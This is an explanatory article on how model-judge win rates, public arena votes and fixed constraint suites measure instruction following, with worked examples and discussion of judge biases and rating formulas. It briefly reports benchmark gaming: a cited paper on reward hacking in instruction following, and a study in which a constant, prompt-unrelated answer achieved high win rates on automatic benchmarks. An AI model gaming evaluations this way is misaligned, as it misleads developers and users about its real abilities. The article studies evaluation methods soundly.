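# How pairwise comparison, public arena voting and fixed test suites measure instruction following in language models

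## What following an instruction means, and three ways to score it

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a prompt asks, in the way the prompt asks. People who build software on these models depend on this ability, because a program that expects three items in a list may fail when it receives four. Developers report instruction-following scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them.

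Most of those scores come from three kinds of evaluation. In a pairwise comparison, a judge, either a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. On a public arena, visitors write their own prompts and vote on answers from two anonymous models. A fixed suite gives every model the same prompts and scores the answers by the same rules, usually against requirements stated in the prompts. These methods can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, because a judge or voter may prefer the answer that meets fewer of the stated requirements.

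### Requests, constraints and what the user leaves out

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) splits a typical prompt into a request, the task the user wants done, and constraints, the stated conditions the answer must meet. In "Describe dogs in exactly three paragraphs", the request is "describe dogs" and the constraint is "in exactly three paragraphs". Compliance means meeting the stated constraints, whatever the answer is otherwise like. Response quality is how well the answer does the task, apart from the constraints.

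Some constraints are much easier to check than others. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) distinguishes hard constraints on length or keywords from soft constraints on reasoning method, style or structure. Most hard constraints can be checked by counting. Soft constraints need a reader's judgement, and they also make compliance harder to separate from quality. For example, a prompt that asks for a *vivid* description of dogs makes vividness a requirement, though it would normally be a matter of response quality.

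Chatbot Arena, the largest public arena for language models, opened in 2023 and later took the names LMArena and Arena. To show what its instruction-following category covers, its staff give the example of a prompt for a three-paragraph description of dogs, with exactly five adjectives in each paragraph and a bulleted list of three care tips at the end. The request is to describe dogs and advise on their care, and the required numbers, list format and placement are constraints on the response.

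Here are two invented answers. The first paragraph of Answer A has five adjectives: "Dogs are domestic animals. They have keen noses and sharp teeth. They are loyal and social." Its other two paragraphs are just as correct and dull. Answer B is longer and begins with two sentences that contain seven adjectives: "A cold, wet nose finds your hand before the alarm does. Behind it comes a hopeful, shaggy animal, tail drumming on the wooden floor, certain that breakfast will be glorious."

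| Constraint | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Three paragraphs of description | met | met |
| Exactly five adjectives in each | met | missed (seven, nine and six) |
| Bulleted list at the end | met | met |
| Three care tips | met | missed (four) |

The table leaves out much that the user presumably wants. The facts about dogs should be true, and the tips should not hurt the dog, though the prompt mentions neither. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a user's immediate desires from final goals and from "background desiderata", standards the user might never think to mention. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several. Someone who asks for a fix to one bug wants the whole program to work, and probably does not want it rewritten in a different programming language. Askell and Carlsmith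 say that helpfulness means neither "naive instruction-following" nor "pleasing the user", so by their definition neither a compliance score nor a preference score alone fully measures helpfulness. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a related distinction between the letter and the spirit of an instruction.

Unstated intentions are hard to test. For *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 scenarios for AI agents in which the request sounds simple but the right solution depends on something the user never said, such as a privacy boundary or an accessibility need. The agent can discover it by exploring its simulated environment. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Such a test has to use the scenario writer's idea of what the user meant instead of the user's own, so its results depend on a judgement that counting adjectives does not require.

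### How preference became the evidence

Before chatbots, researchers used the phrase "instruction following" for systems that find their way through a simulated environment from written directions. Other researchers produced the models FLAN and T0 by training language models on public datasets with a written instruction attached to each task. The current sense comes mostly from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3 and released in January 2022.

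GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text, which differs from doing what a user wants. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to help train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The labelers wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 further on them. The labelers then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

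The test, like the training, relied on labelers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues named labeler preference as their main metric, and OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says the company measured how well InstructGPT follows instructions "by having labelers compare its outputs to those from GPT‑3". Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

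That preference depended on many things. Labelers in the final evaluation had written guidance to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and to put truth and harmlessness first for most tasks. Helpfulness included following the user's intention, using clear language and not rambling. For borderline cases, the guidance included the question "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". An answer that broke a constraint could still win on any of these grounds.

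The study also measured compliance, though only as a side measurement. Labelers marked whether each output satisfied the constraint in the instruction and, separately, whether it failed to attempt the right task at all. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on both counts, so preference and compliance agreed in this comparison. That agreement is limited evidence, because GPT-3 was such a weak opponent. In one example the team picked out, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned more story prompts, while InstructGPT started telling the story. Almost any measure would separate those two outputs. The choice of measure starts to matter when both models attempt the task, as A and B do. Ouyang and colleagues report that even InstructGPT got worse when a prompt combined several constraints or fixed the number of sentences in a summary.

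There was still a decent case for relying on preference. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 26.3% contained explicit constraints (leaving aside a handful about safety). Most of the rest stated nothing that could be checked, so somebody had to judge whether the answer was good. But according to the paper, the labelers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the writers meant. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

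*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines instruction following as correctly parsing an open-ended instruction and adhering to its specified requirements, and treats it as objective and separate from taste. Its test set, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more engaging tone. Expert annotators agreed on the right choice 94% of the time, compared with 66% and 63% for human annotators in two earlier preference datasets. Chance agreement would be 50%. Some of the difference comes from the design, since Zeng and colleagues removed or rewrote pairs with no objective winner. Still, the result shows that people can agree on compliance when one answer clearly follows the instruction and the other doesn't.

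### The dog answers under each evaluation

In a pairwise comparison, whether A or B wins depends on what the judge looks for. A judge who counts the adjectives and the tips picks A, while one who reads for charm picks B. Either way, the score records one win but not the reason for it.

Voters on a public arena write their own prompts, so they know better than any hired labeler what the prompts are for. A teacher who needs fifteen adjectives for a grammar exercise will probably count them, but someone trying out two models for fun probably won't, and may well vote for B. So although a vote is good evidence of which answer the voter liked, it only weakly indicates whether either answer followed the instruction.

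A fixed suite of the usual kind goes through the constraints one at a time, either with short programs called verifiers or with a judge who marks the answer against a list of requirements, a rubric. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well model judges do this work, gives the standard formula. For an answer $y$ to a prompt with $n$ constraints,

$$r_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k$$

where $j_k$ is 1 if the answer meets constraint $k$ and 0 if it does not. A scores 4/4 = 1 and B scores 2/4 = 0.5. B's better prose earns it nothing. The 0.5 also depends on how the author of the list divided up the prompt. If each paragraph's adjective count were a constraint of its own, there would be six constraints, and B would score 2/6, or 0.33, for exactly the same text. A stricter rule gives credit only when an answer meets every constraint, and then A gets 1 and B gets 0.

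These categories overlap, since "fixed" describes the prompts and "pairwise" describes the scoring. AlpacaEval, for example, has a fixed list of prompts, but a model judge compares the answers, so the score reflects the judge's preferences.

### Relative and absolute scores

A win rate is a relative score because it depends on the opponent. The same InstructGPT model won 85% of its comparisons with plain GPT-3 but only 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt containing worked examples to imitate. The formula above gives an absolute score, so B gets 0.5 whichever other models answer the prompt.

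With relative scores, an answer can win without being right. If two models both give four care tips, one may still win the comparison, and a model can climb a ranking of this kind while breaking constraints as often as before. Absolute scores have a maximum, so they can't separate answers that meet every constraint. A third answer that met them all and was also a pleasure to read would score 1, the same as A.

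An absolute score can measure something other than compliance. Ouyang and colleagues also had labelers rate the overall quality of each output from 1 to 7, which is an absolute score of something close to preference. In LLMBar, the judgment is a relative choice between two answers, but it depends on compliance.

### Who chooses the prompts

In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator picks the prompts and can draw them from real use. OpenAI took most of its InstructGPT prompts from customers using a trial interface. About 57% of these asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. Public datasets at the time leaned towards classification and question answering because a program could mark the answers. Ouyang and colleagues think this difference is one reason labelers preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 trained on the FLAN datasets,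 by 78% to 22%. Designers of any fixed suite face the same temptation to test what is easy to mark.

On an arena, users decide what to test with each prompt they submit. Chatbot Arena had collected more than 2 million prompts by the time its staff published the dog example. Users didn't have to include constraints in those prompts, so the staff have to identify afterwards which ones test instruction following.

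The designers of a fixed suite choose its prompts, and the survey in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) shows that their sources differ. One team took real queries from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and broke them into tasks, contexts and constraints. Another generated 21,000 test cases by combining one to three checkable constraints per instruction. Every generated prompt tests compliance, so a few hundred can provide a lot of evidence about it. But the designers also choose the mix of constraints, and a model that does well on that mix may do worse on what users actually ask for.

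### Comparing two rankings

Win rates, arena ratings and fractions of constraints met are in different units, so researchers usually compare two tests by how they rank the same models. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose a fixed suite ranks four models K, L, M, N from best to worst, and an arena ranks them L, K, M, N. Four models make six pairs. The two tests agree about five of the pairs and disagree about one, K against L. Kendall's version of the coefficient subtracts disagreements from agreements and divides by the number of pairs:

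$$\tau = \frac{5-1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Spearman's version works from how far each model moves. K and L each shift by one place and the others stay put, so the squared shifts add up to 2, and for $n$ models without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{60} = 0.8$$

The same two rankings therefore give 0.67 or 0.8 depending on the coefficient, so an agreement figure means little unless the coefficient is named. The figure also depends on which models are compared. If four weak models are added, and both tests rank them last in the same order, there are 28 pairs and still only one disagreement. Kendall's coefficient rises to 26/28, or 0.93, even though the tests still disagree about which model is best.

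## Pairwise comparison by a model judge

Paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with those of 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement between GPT-4 and humans was close to 100% when one model was much better than the other, but about 70% when the two were evenly matched.

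This is good evidence that a model judge can predict which answer people will prefer. It is much weaker evidence that the judge notices broken constraints, because the labelers, like the judge, were choosing the better answer overall. Test sets such as LLMBar address that question separately.

### From two answers to a win rate

Suppose the dog prompt is on a fixed list of prompts. The model under test, the candidate, writes Answer A. Another model, the baseline, has already written Answer B, and the judge compares every candidate's answer with it. The evaluator puts the prompt and both answers into a judge prompt, a set of instructions for the judge.

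The judge prompt that Zheng and colleagues published tells the judge to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better". It also lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors. Instruction following comes first, but the judge gives one verdict based on all of these factors. It writes a short explanation and chooses the first answer, the second answer or a tie.

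After repeating this for $N$ prompts, the evaluator averages the results:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

A candidate model's win rate is the average of $p_i$, the probability, according to the judge, that the candidate's answer to prompt $i$ is the better one. If the judge gives the candidate probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 on three prompts, its win rate is 60%. A simpler version counts each comparison as a win or a loss, which gives the same candidate two wins out of three, or 67%. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports both versions for AlpacaEval, so readers need to know which version a win rate uses before comparing it with another.

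### Three designs

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench to test conversation and instruction following. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding, and each question has a second turn that builds on the first. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4, the judge, can compare two models' answers, but for the usual MT-Bench score it grades each answer separately from 1 to 10. The score is the average over all 160 turns. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 in 2023, which left later models little room to score higher.

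AlpacaEval has 805 short instructions, meant to represent what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. Its leaderboard originally compared each model with Davinci003, an OpenAI model that predates GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge by the time *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) revised the scoring. AlpacaEval's developers warn in its documentation that the instructions may not represent advanced use, and they advise against relying on the score to decide whether to release a model.

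In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) searched Chatbot Arena for harder prompts to use in Arena-Hard-Auto. They started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. Clustering software sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Li and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. They picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

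The dog prompt would probably not pass this filter. It asks for a specific output with several parts, but it is unlikely to score above five because it requires little problem-solving or technical accuracy. Since the filter mostly keeps technical problems, a model's win rate on them is weak evidence of how well it handles everyday writing requests with detailed formatting requirements.

To score a model on Arena-Hard-Auto, GPT-4 Turbo first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the candidate's answer with the baseline's and chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Writing its own answer first can help a judge avoid errors. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten math questions in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including on a problem it could solve by itself. Having it work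 out a solution before judging cut the failures to 6, and showing it a solution it had produced separately cut them to 3.

Li and colleagues then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts, which turns wins and losses into one strength rating per language model, and report the result as a win rate against the baseline. The second version of the test added creative writing and newer baselines, according to *JudgeArena* (2026).

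| Test | Prompts | Baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | none for the usual score; GPT-3.5 Turbo in pairwise mode | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, first version | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

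Harder prompts helped to tell models apart. Li and colleagues calculated a margin of error for each of 20 models and counted the pairs whose margins did not overlap. Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the pairs, AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench only 22.6%. But the choice of prompts may affect the models' ranking less. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) replaced the filtered prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking barely changed. The choice of baseline and the wording of the judge prompt had more effect.

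### Position bias

Model judges often favor an answer because of where it appears in the judge prompt. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, so that the two answers were very similar, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 favored the answer shown first in 75% of cases, even though the judge prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

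Evaluators usually correct for position bias by running every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if an answer wins in both positions, and otherwise call the result a tie. Arena-Hard-Auto keeps both verdicts, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 judgments. AlpacaEval randomizes the order, so the bias should average out over its 805 instructions.

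Judging each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, makes the comparison fair but doesn't make the judge better at assessing quality. If a judge always picks the first answer, the candidate wins once and loses once on every prompt, so its win rate is 50% regardless of the quality of its answers. A weaker position bias also pulls win rates toward 50%, which makes a good model harder to distinguish from a mediocre one.

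More recent judges have the same problem, to very different degrees. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, compared with about half if the winner were chosen at random.

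Even the direction of position bias varies between judges. Judge models from 2023 mostly favored the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which showed each pair of summaries in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second for 794 pairs and whichever came first for one. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. An evaluator who changes judges therefore has to measure the bias again.

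### Length bias and how AlpacaEval corrects for it

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and put the reworded list above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%.

GPT-4 did well as a judge when answers were padded with crude repetition, but its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, was still easily swayed by longer answers. On AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, but a model's score should not depend this much on one sentence in the prompt.

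Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. They fitted a regression that predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers the candidate $m$ to the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

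The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Inside it are three terms:

- The first, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the general difference in strength between the two models.
- The term with $\phi_{m,b}$ is the effect of length. It divides the difference in length between the answers $z_m$ and $z_b$ by its standard deviation, a measure of how much that difference usually varies. The tanh function flattens large values, so making a long answer even longer has less and less effect. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect for this pair of models.
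- The last term allows for differences between instructions. $\gamma_x$ measures how hard an instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ adjusts for how the candidate's results change with that difficulty.

After fitting the regression to the judge's actual verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero. For each instruction $i$, a number $s_i$ made up of the other two terms is left inside the logistic function. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the resulting probabilities over all $N$ instructions:

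$$s_i = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \gamma_i(\psi_m - \psi_b) \qquad\qquad \text{win rate}_{LC} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_i}}$$

For the detailed GPT-4 Turbo answers, the raw win rate of 64.3% shrank to 51.6%. A simplified calculation, which treats all instructions as alike, shows how. The number inside the logistic function that produces a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$:

$$\ln\frac{0.643}{0.357} \approx 0.588 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.516}{0.484} \approx 0.064$$

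The regression attributes the difference, 0.524, to length. If the detailed answers were one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, $\tanh(1) \approx 0.762$ and $\phi$ would be about 0.69. Without the length term, only 0.064 is left, which corresponds to a win rate of 51.6%, a sensible result for a model compared with itself.

The correction worked less well for the concise answers, which rose from 22.9% to 41.9%, still well short of 50%. Either the regression underestimates the effect of length, or the short answers left out something useful. Models that naturally write short answers also gained. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places.

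The choice between raw and length-controlled win rates can change an experiment's conclusion. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen3 model had a raw win rate of 69.4% and a length-controlled rate of 59.4%. Further training with GRPO, a standard method, cut its average answer length from 3,147 to 1,756. Its raw win rate rose by less than 3 points, while its length-controlled rate rose by almost 18.

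Li and colleagues extended the same idea to formatting with style control for Arena-Hard-Auto, which adds answer length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with style control.

These corrections assume that length and formatting are distractions, which is wrong when the user has asked for them. If a prompt asks for exactly 50 words, a 200-word answer should lose because it breaks that constraint. The AlpacaEval regression has no term for whether the user specified a length, so it treats this case the same as ordinary wordiness.

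### Judges and their own answers

A judge may also favor its own writing. Zheng and colleagues compared model judges with human ones on MT-Bench and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the models were biased toward their own answers.

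*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) offers a possible reason why model judges prefer their own text. The three models it tested could all identify their own text more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own text changed in proportion. This suggests that a judge responds to something recognizable in its own writing as well as to quality.

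It is hard to rule out, though, that judges favor their own answers because those answers are better. A strong model that compares its own answers with a very weak model's should choose its own every time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that some early measurements would count this as bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) adds that many studies used the same pool of models as judges and competitors, so each judge faced a different set of opponents. The 10% and 25% figures avoid the first problem because they measure the difference from human verdicts on the same models, but they come from a small sample.

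In a small check by Dubois and colleagues, self-preference did not change the order of the models, which is what matters most for a leaderboard. Mistral Large won 32.7% of its comparisons with the GPT-4 Turbo baseline when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge. But Mistral Large also scored the three other models in the check 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so self-preference probably explains only part of the increase. Mistral Large still ranked itself third, behind GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

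Li and colleagues found that on Arena-Hard-Auto, the GPT-4 Turbo judge ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's slightly lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced the difference.

### Style and substance

Even after correcting for length and formatting, a judge's verdict may depend more on how an answer sounds than on whether it is right. Feuer and colleagues changed the Arena-Hard-Auto judge prompt so that the judge rated completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness as well as giving an overall verdict. Across a set of models and four judges, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

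The 0.999 alone doesn't show that style decided the verdicts. A judge that likes an answer overall might raise its style rating to match, and models that write well may also get more facts right. So Feuer and colleagues also altered the answers of their top-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini, a cheaper judge, evaluate them. A sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96%, and compressing the answers lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered it by 13%.

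The comparison isn't quite even, since sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error only one fact. Some style changes also mattered much less than sarcasm, with repetitive, bland wording lowering the score by only 8%. Still, most users would rather have a correct answer in an irritating tone than a polite one that is wrong on an important point, yet this judge scored sarcasm lower than the factual error.

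Their third result is the most important for instruction following. They took versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had already been trained on example answers and trained them further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the scores before and after this preference training. The instruction-following score is an average over existing tests that have definite right answers.

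| First-stage training data | Arena-Hard-Auto | Instruction-following tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 43.8 → 44.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 41.4 → 39.4 |

The win rate rose each time, and for Magpie it more than doubled. The instruction-following scores all changed by less than their margins of error, about 3.5 points. The preference training may have improved the answers in ways that those tests don't measure. But a developer who looked only at the win rate would have reported a large improvement in instruction following, when the direct tests showed almost none. The models were small, and Feuer and colleagues caution that other judge-based tests may behave differently.

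A constant answer unrelated to the prompts has also obtained high win rates on all three tests, as *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) demonstrated.

### What developers report in 2026

The judges in the 2023 experiments, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, are now several generations old, but model developers still use the tests. Nvidia's March report *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives results on the second version of Arena-Hard-Auto, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 is the default judge in the test's code, but according to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the documentation gives Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official configuration. Two developers can therefore publish scores under the same test name with different judges, and only one of them may have corrected for style.

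Nvidia's April report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), lists two scores for chat and instruction following: 73.88 on Arena-Hard-Auto's hard prompts and 72.58 on IFBench, a fixed suite of constraints that programs can check. The scores measure different things, since Arena-Hard-Auto compares the model's answers with o3-mini's and IFBench counts how often the model meets stated constraints. Two compressed copies of the model scored about 76 on Arena-Hard-Auto. Compression rarely improves a model, so a difference of two points on this test is probably noise.

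AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench are now used mainly in research on training methods. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate as its main measure, and *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench together, with GPT-4-based judges for MT-Bench. A relative score suits this work reasonably well, because the researchers want to know which training method produces the best version of one small model. However, AlpacaEval's baseline is becoming outdated. The Qwen3 model with the 69.4% raw win rate has only 4 billion parameters, and it reached 79.9% after training by another method. As more models beat the baseline on most prompts, their scores have less room to differ.

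### When both answers break the instruction

Correcting for order, length and style makes a win rate a better measure of preference, but the score is still relative, so an answer can win even if it breaks the instruction. Ties are also ambiguous, because the judge may declare one when both answers to the MT-Bench rewrite request comply fully or when neither has any sentence that starts with A.

Over a whole test, such cases can reverse a ranking. Suppose each of 100 prompts contains one constraint. Model P meets 40 of the constraints but writes so well that the judge prefers it to the baseline 70 times. Model Q meets 90 in plainer prose and wins 55 times. P leads by 15 points on win rate, although Q met more than twice as many constraints.

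## How a public arena turns votes into ratings

Arena's ratings, like a model judge's win rates, come from pairwise comparisons and measure preference, not compliance. In Arena, however, the people who wrote the prompts judge the responses. Arena (2026) reported 9.2 million votes on 427 text models in the overview it published on 22 November.

### One vote on the dog prompt

Suppose a visitor types in the dog prompt. Arena picks two models, hides their names and shows their answers, A and B, side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both models before voting, though the average conversation in Arena's early data had only 1.3 turns. The options are A, B, a tie or "both are bad". This visitor likes the cold, wet nose and votes for B. Arena reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

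According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site asks voters to choose between two answers instead of grading them because thousands of strangers would never apply the same grading scale, but each can say which answer they prefer.

Hiding the names keeps people from voting for a company they like, but some visitors try to get around this by asking a model what it is called. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a language model flags these conversations and Arena discards them, removing less than 4% of votes. Arena also limits how many votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10%. Since September 2025, it has dropped votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically unusual. The vote for B would pass all these filters, because Arena has no rule that a winning answer must follow the prompt.

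To find out how careful the voters were, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge a random sample of 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. The students did not know which model wrote which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The study did not examine whether voters notice broken constraints, but voters who miss factual errors could easily miss those too, such as one adjective too many.

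### Fitting the ratings

Arena's first leaderboard used Elo ratings, which come from chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch announcement by the research group that founded the site, ranked nine models on 4,700 votes. An Elo system changes two ratings after every vote. If a model with rating $R$ had an expected result of $E$ and the actual result was $y$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), its new rating is

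$$R_{\text{new}} = R + K(y - E)$$

where $K$ sets the size of the step. An unexpected win therefore earns more than an expected one. The drawback is that the final ratings depend on the order of the votes, with recent ones counting most. That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a language model normally stays the same after its release.

Arena later switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\xi_i$ and assumes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

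$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_i-\xi_j)}} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

The second form uses the published ratings $R$, which are the same strengths multiplied by about 174 and shifted by a constant to put them on the chess scale. On that scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

To find the strengths, Arena's software searches for the values that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For each vote, let $p$ be the probability that the formula gives to a win for model $i$, and let $h$ be 1 if $i$ won and 0 if it lost. The software minimizes the sum over all votes of

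$$-\left(h\log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)\right)$$

This penalty is small when the formula gave the actual result a high probability, and large when the result was a surprise.

The method can rank two models against each other even if voters have never compared them directly. Suppose model X beats Y in 64 of 100 votes, and Y beats Z in 64 of 100. Each result implies a gap of $400\log_{10}(64/36) \approx 100$ points, so X is 200 points ahead of Z, and the formula predicts that X would beat Z 76% of the time. Arena needs this kind of inference because its 427 models form about 91,000 possible pairs.

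The inference works only if one number is enough to describe each model. Suppose X writes charmingly and Z follows formatting instructions exactly. X might then beat Z easily when people ask for stories and lose when they ask for tables. X's rating would average these results over whatever mix of prompts visitors happened to submit.

Arena also shows some pairs of models much more often than others. It gives each vote on the frequent pairs less weight so that those pairs don't dominate the fit. Arena improved this weighting in July 2025 and warned that this would widen the margins of error.

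### What a rating gap is worth

The table applies the formula to Arena's ratings of 22 November 2026. It shows the expected results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was first with 1,527 points, against three other models.

| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Expected result for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 1,501 | 26 | 53.7% |
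| Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model | 1,305 | 222 | 78.2% |

For the second row, the calculation is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-26/400}} = \frac{1}{1+0.861} \approx 0.537$$

So the best model on the list is expected to do only slightly better than a coin toss against the tenth. The models from sixth to tenth place are within three points of one another, which is worth less than half a percentage point. Even the small IBM model should win more than one vote in five against the leader. (By default the fit also includes style control, so these figures are for answers of similar length and formatting.)

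Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Nobody can therefore convert a rating of 1,527 into a share of constraints met or prompts answered correctly.

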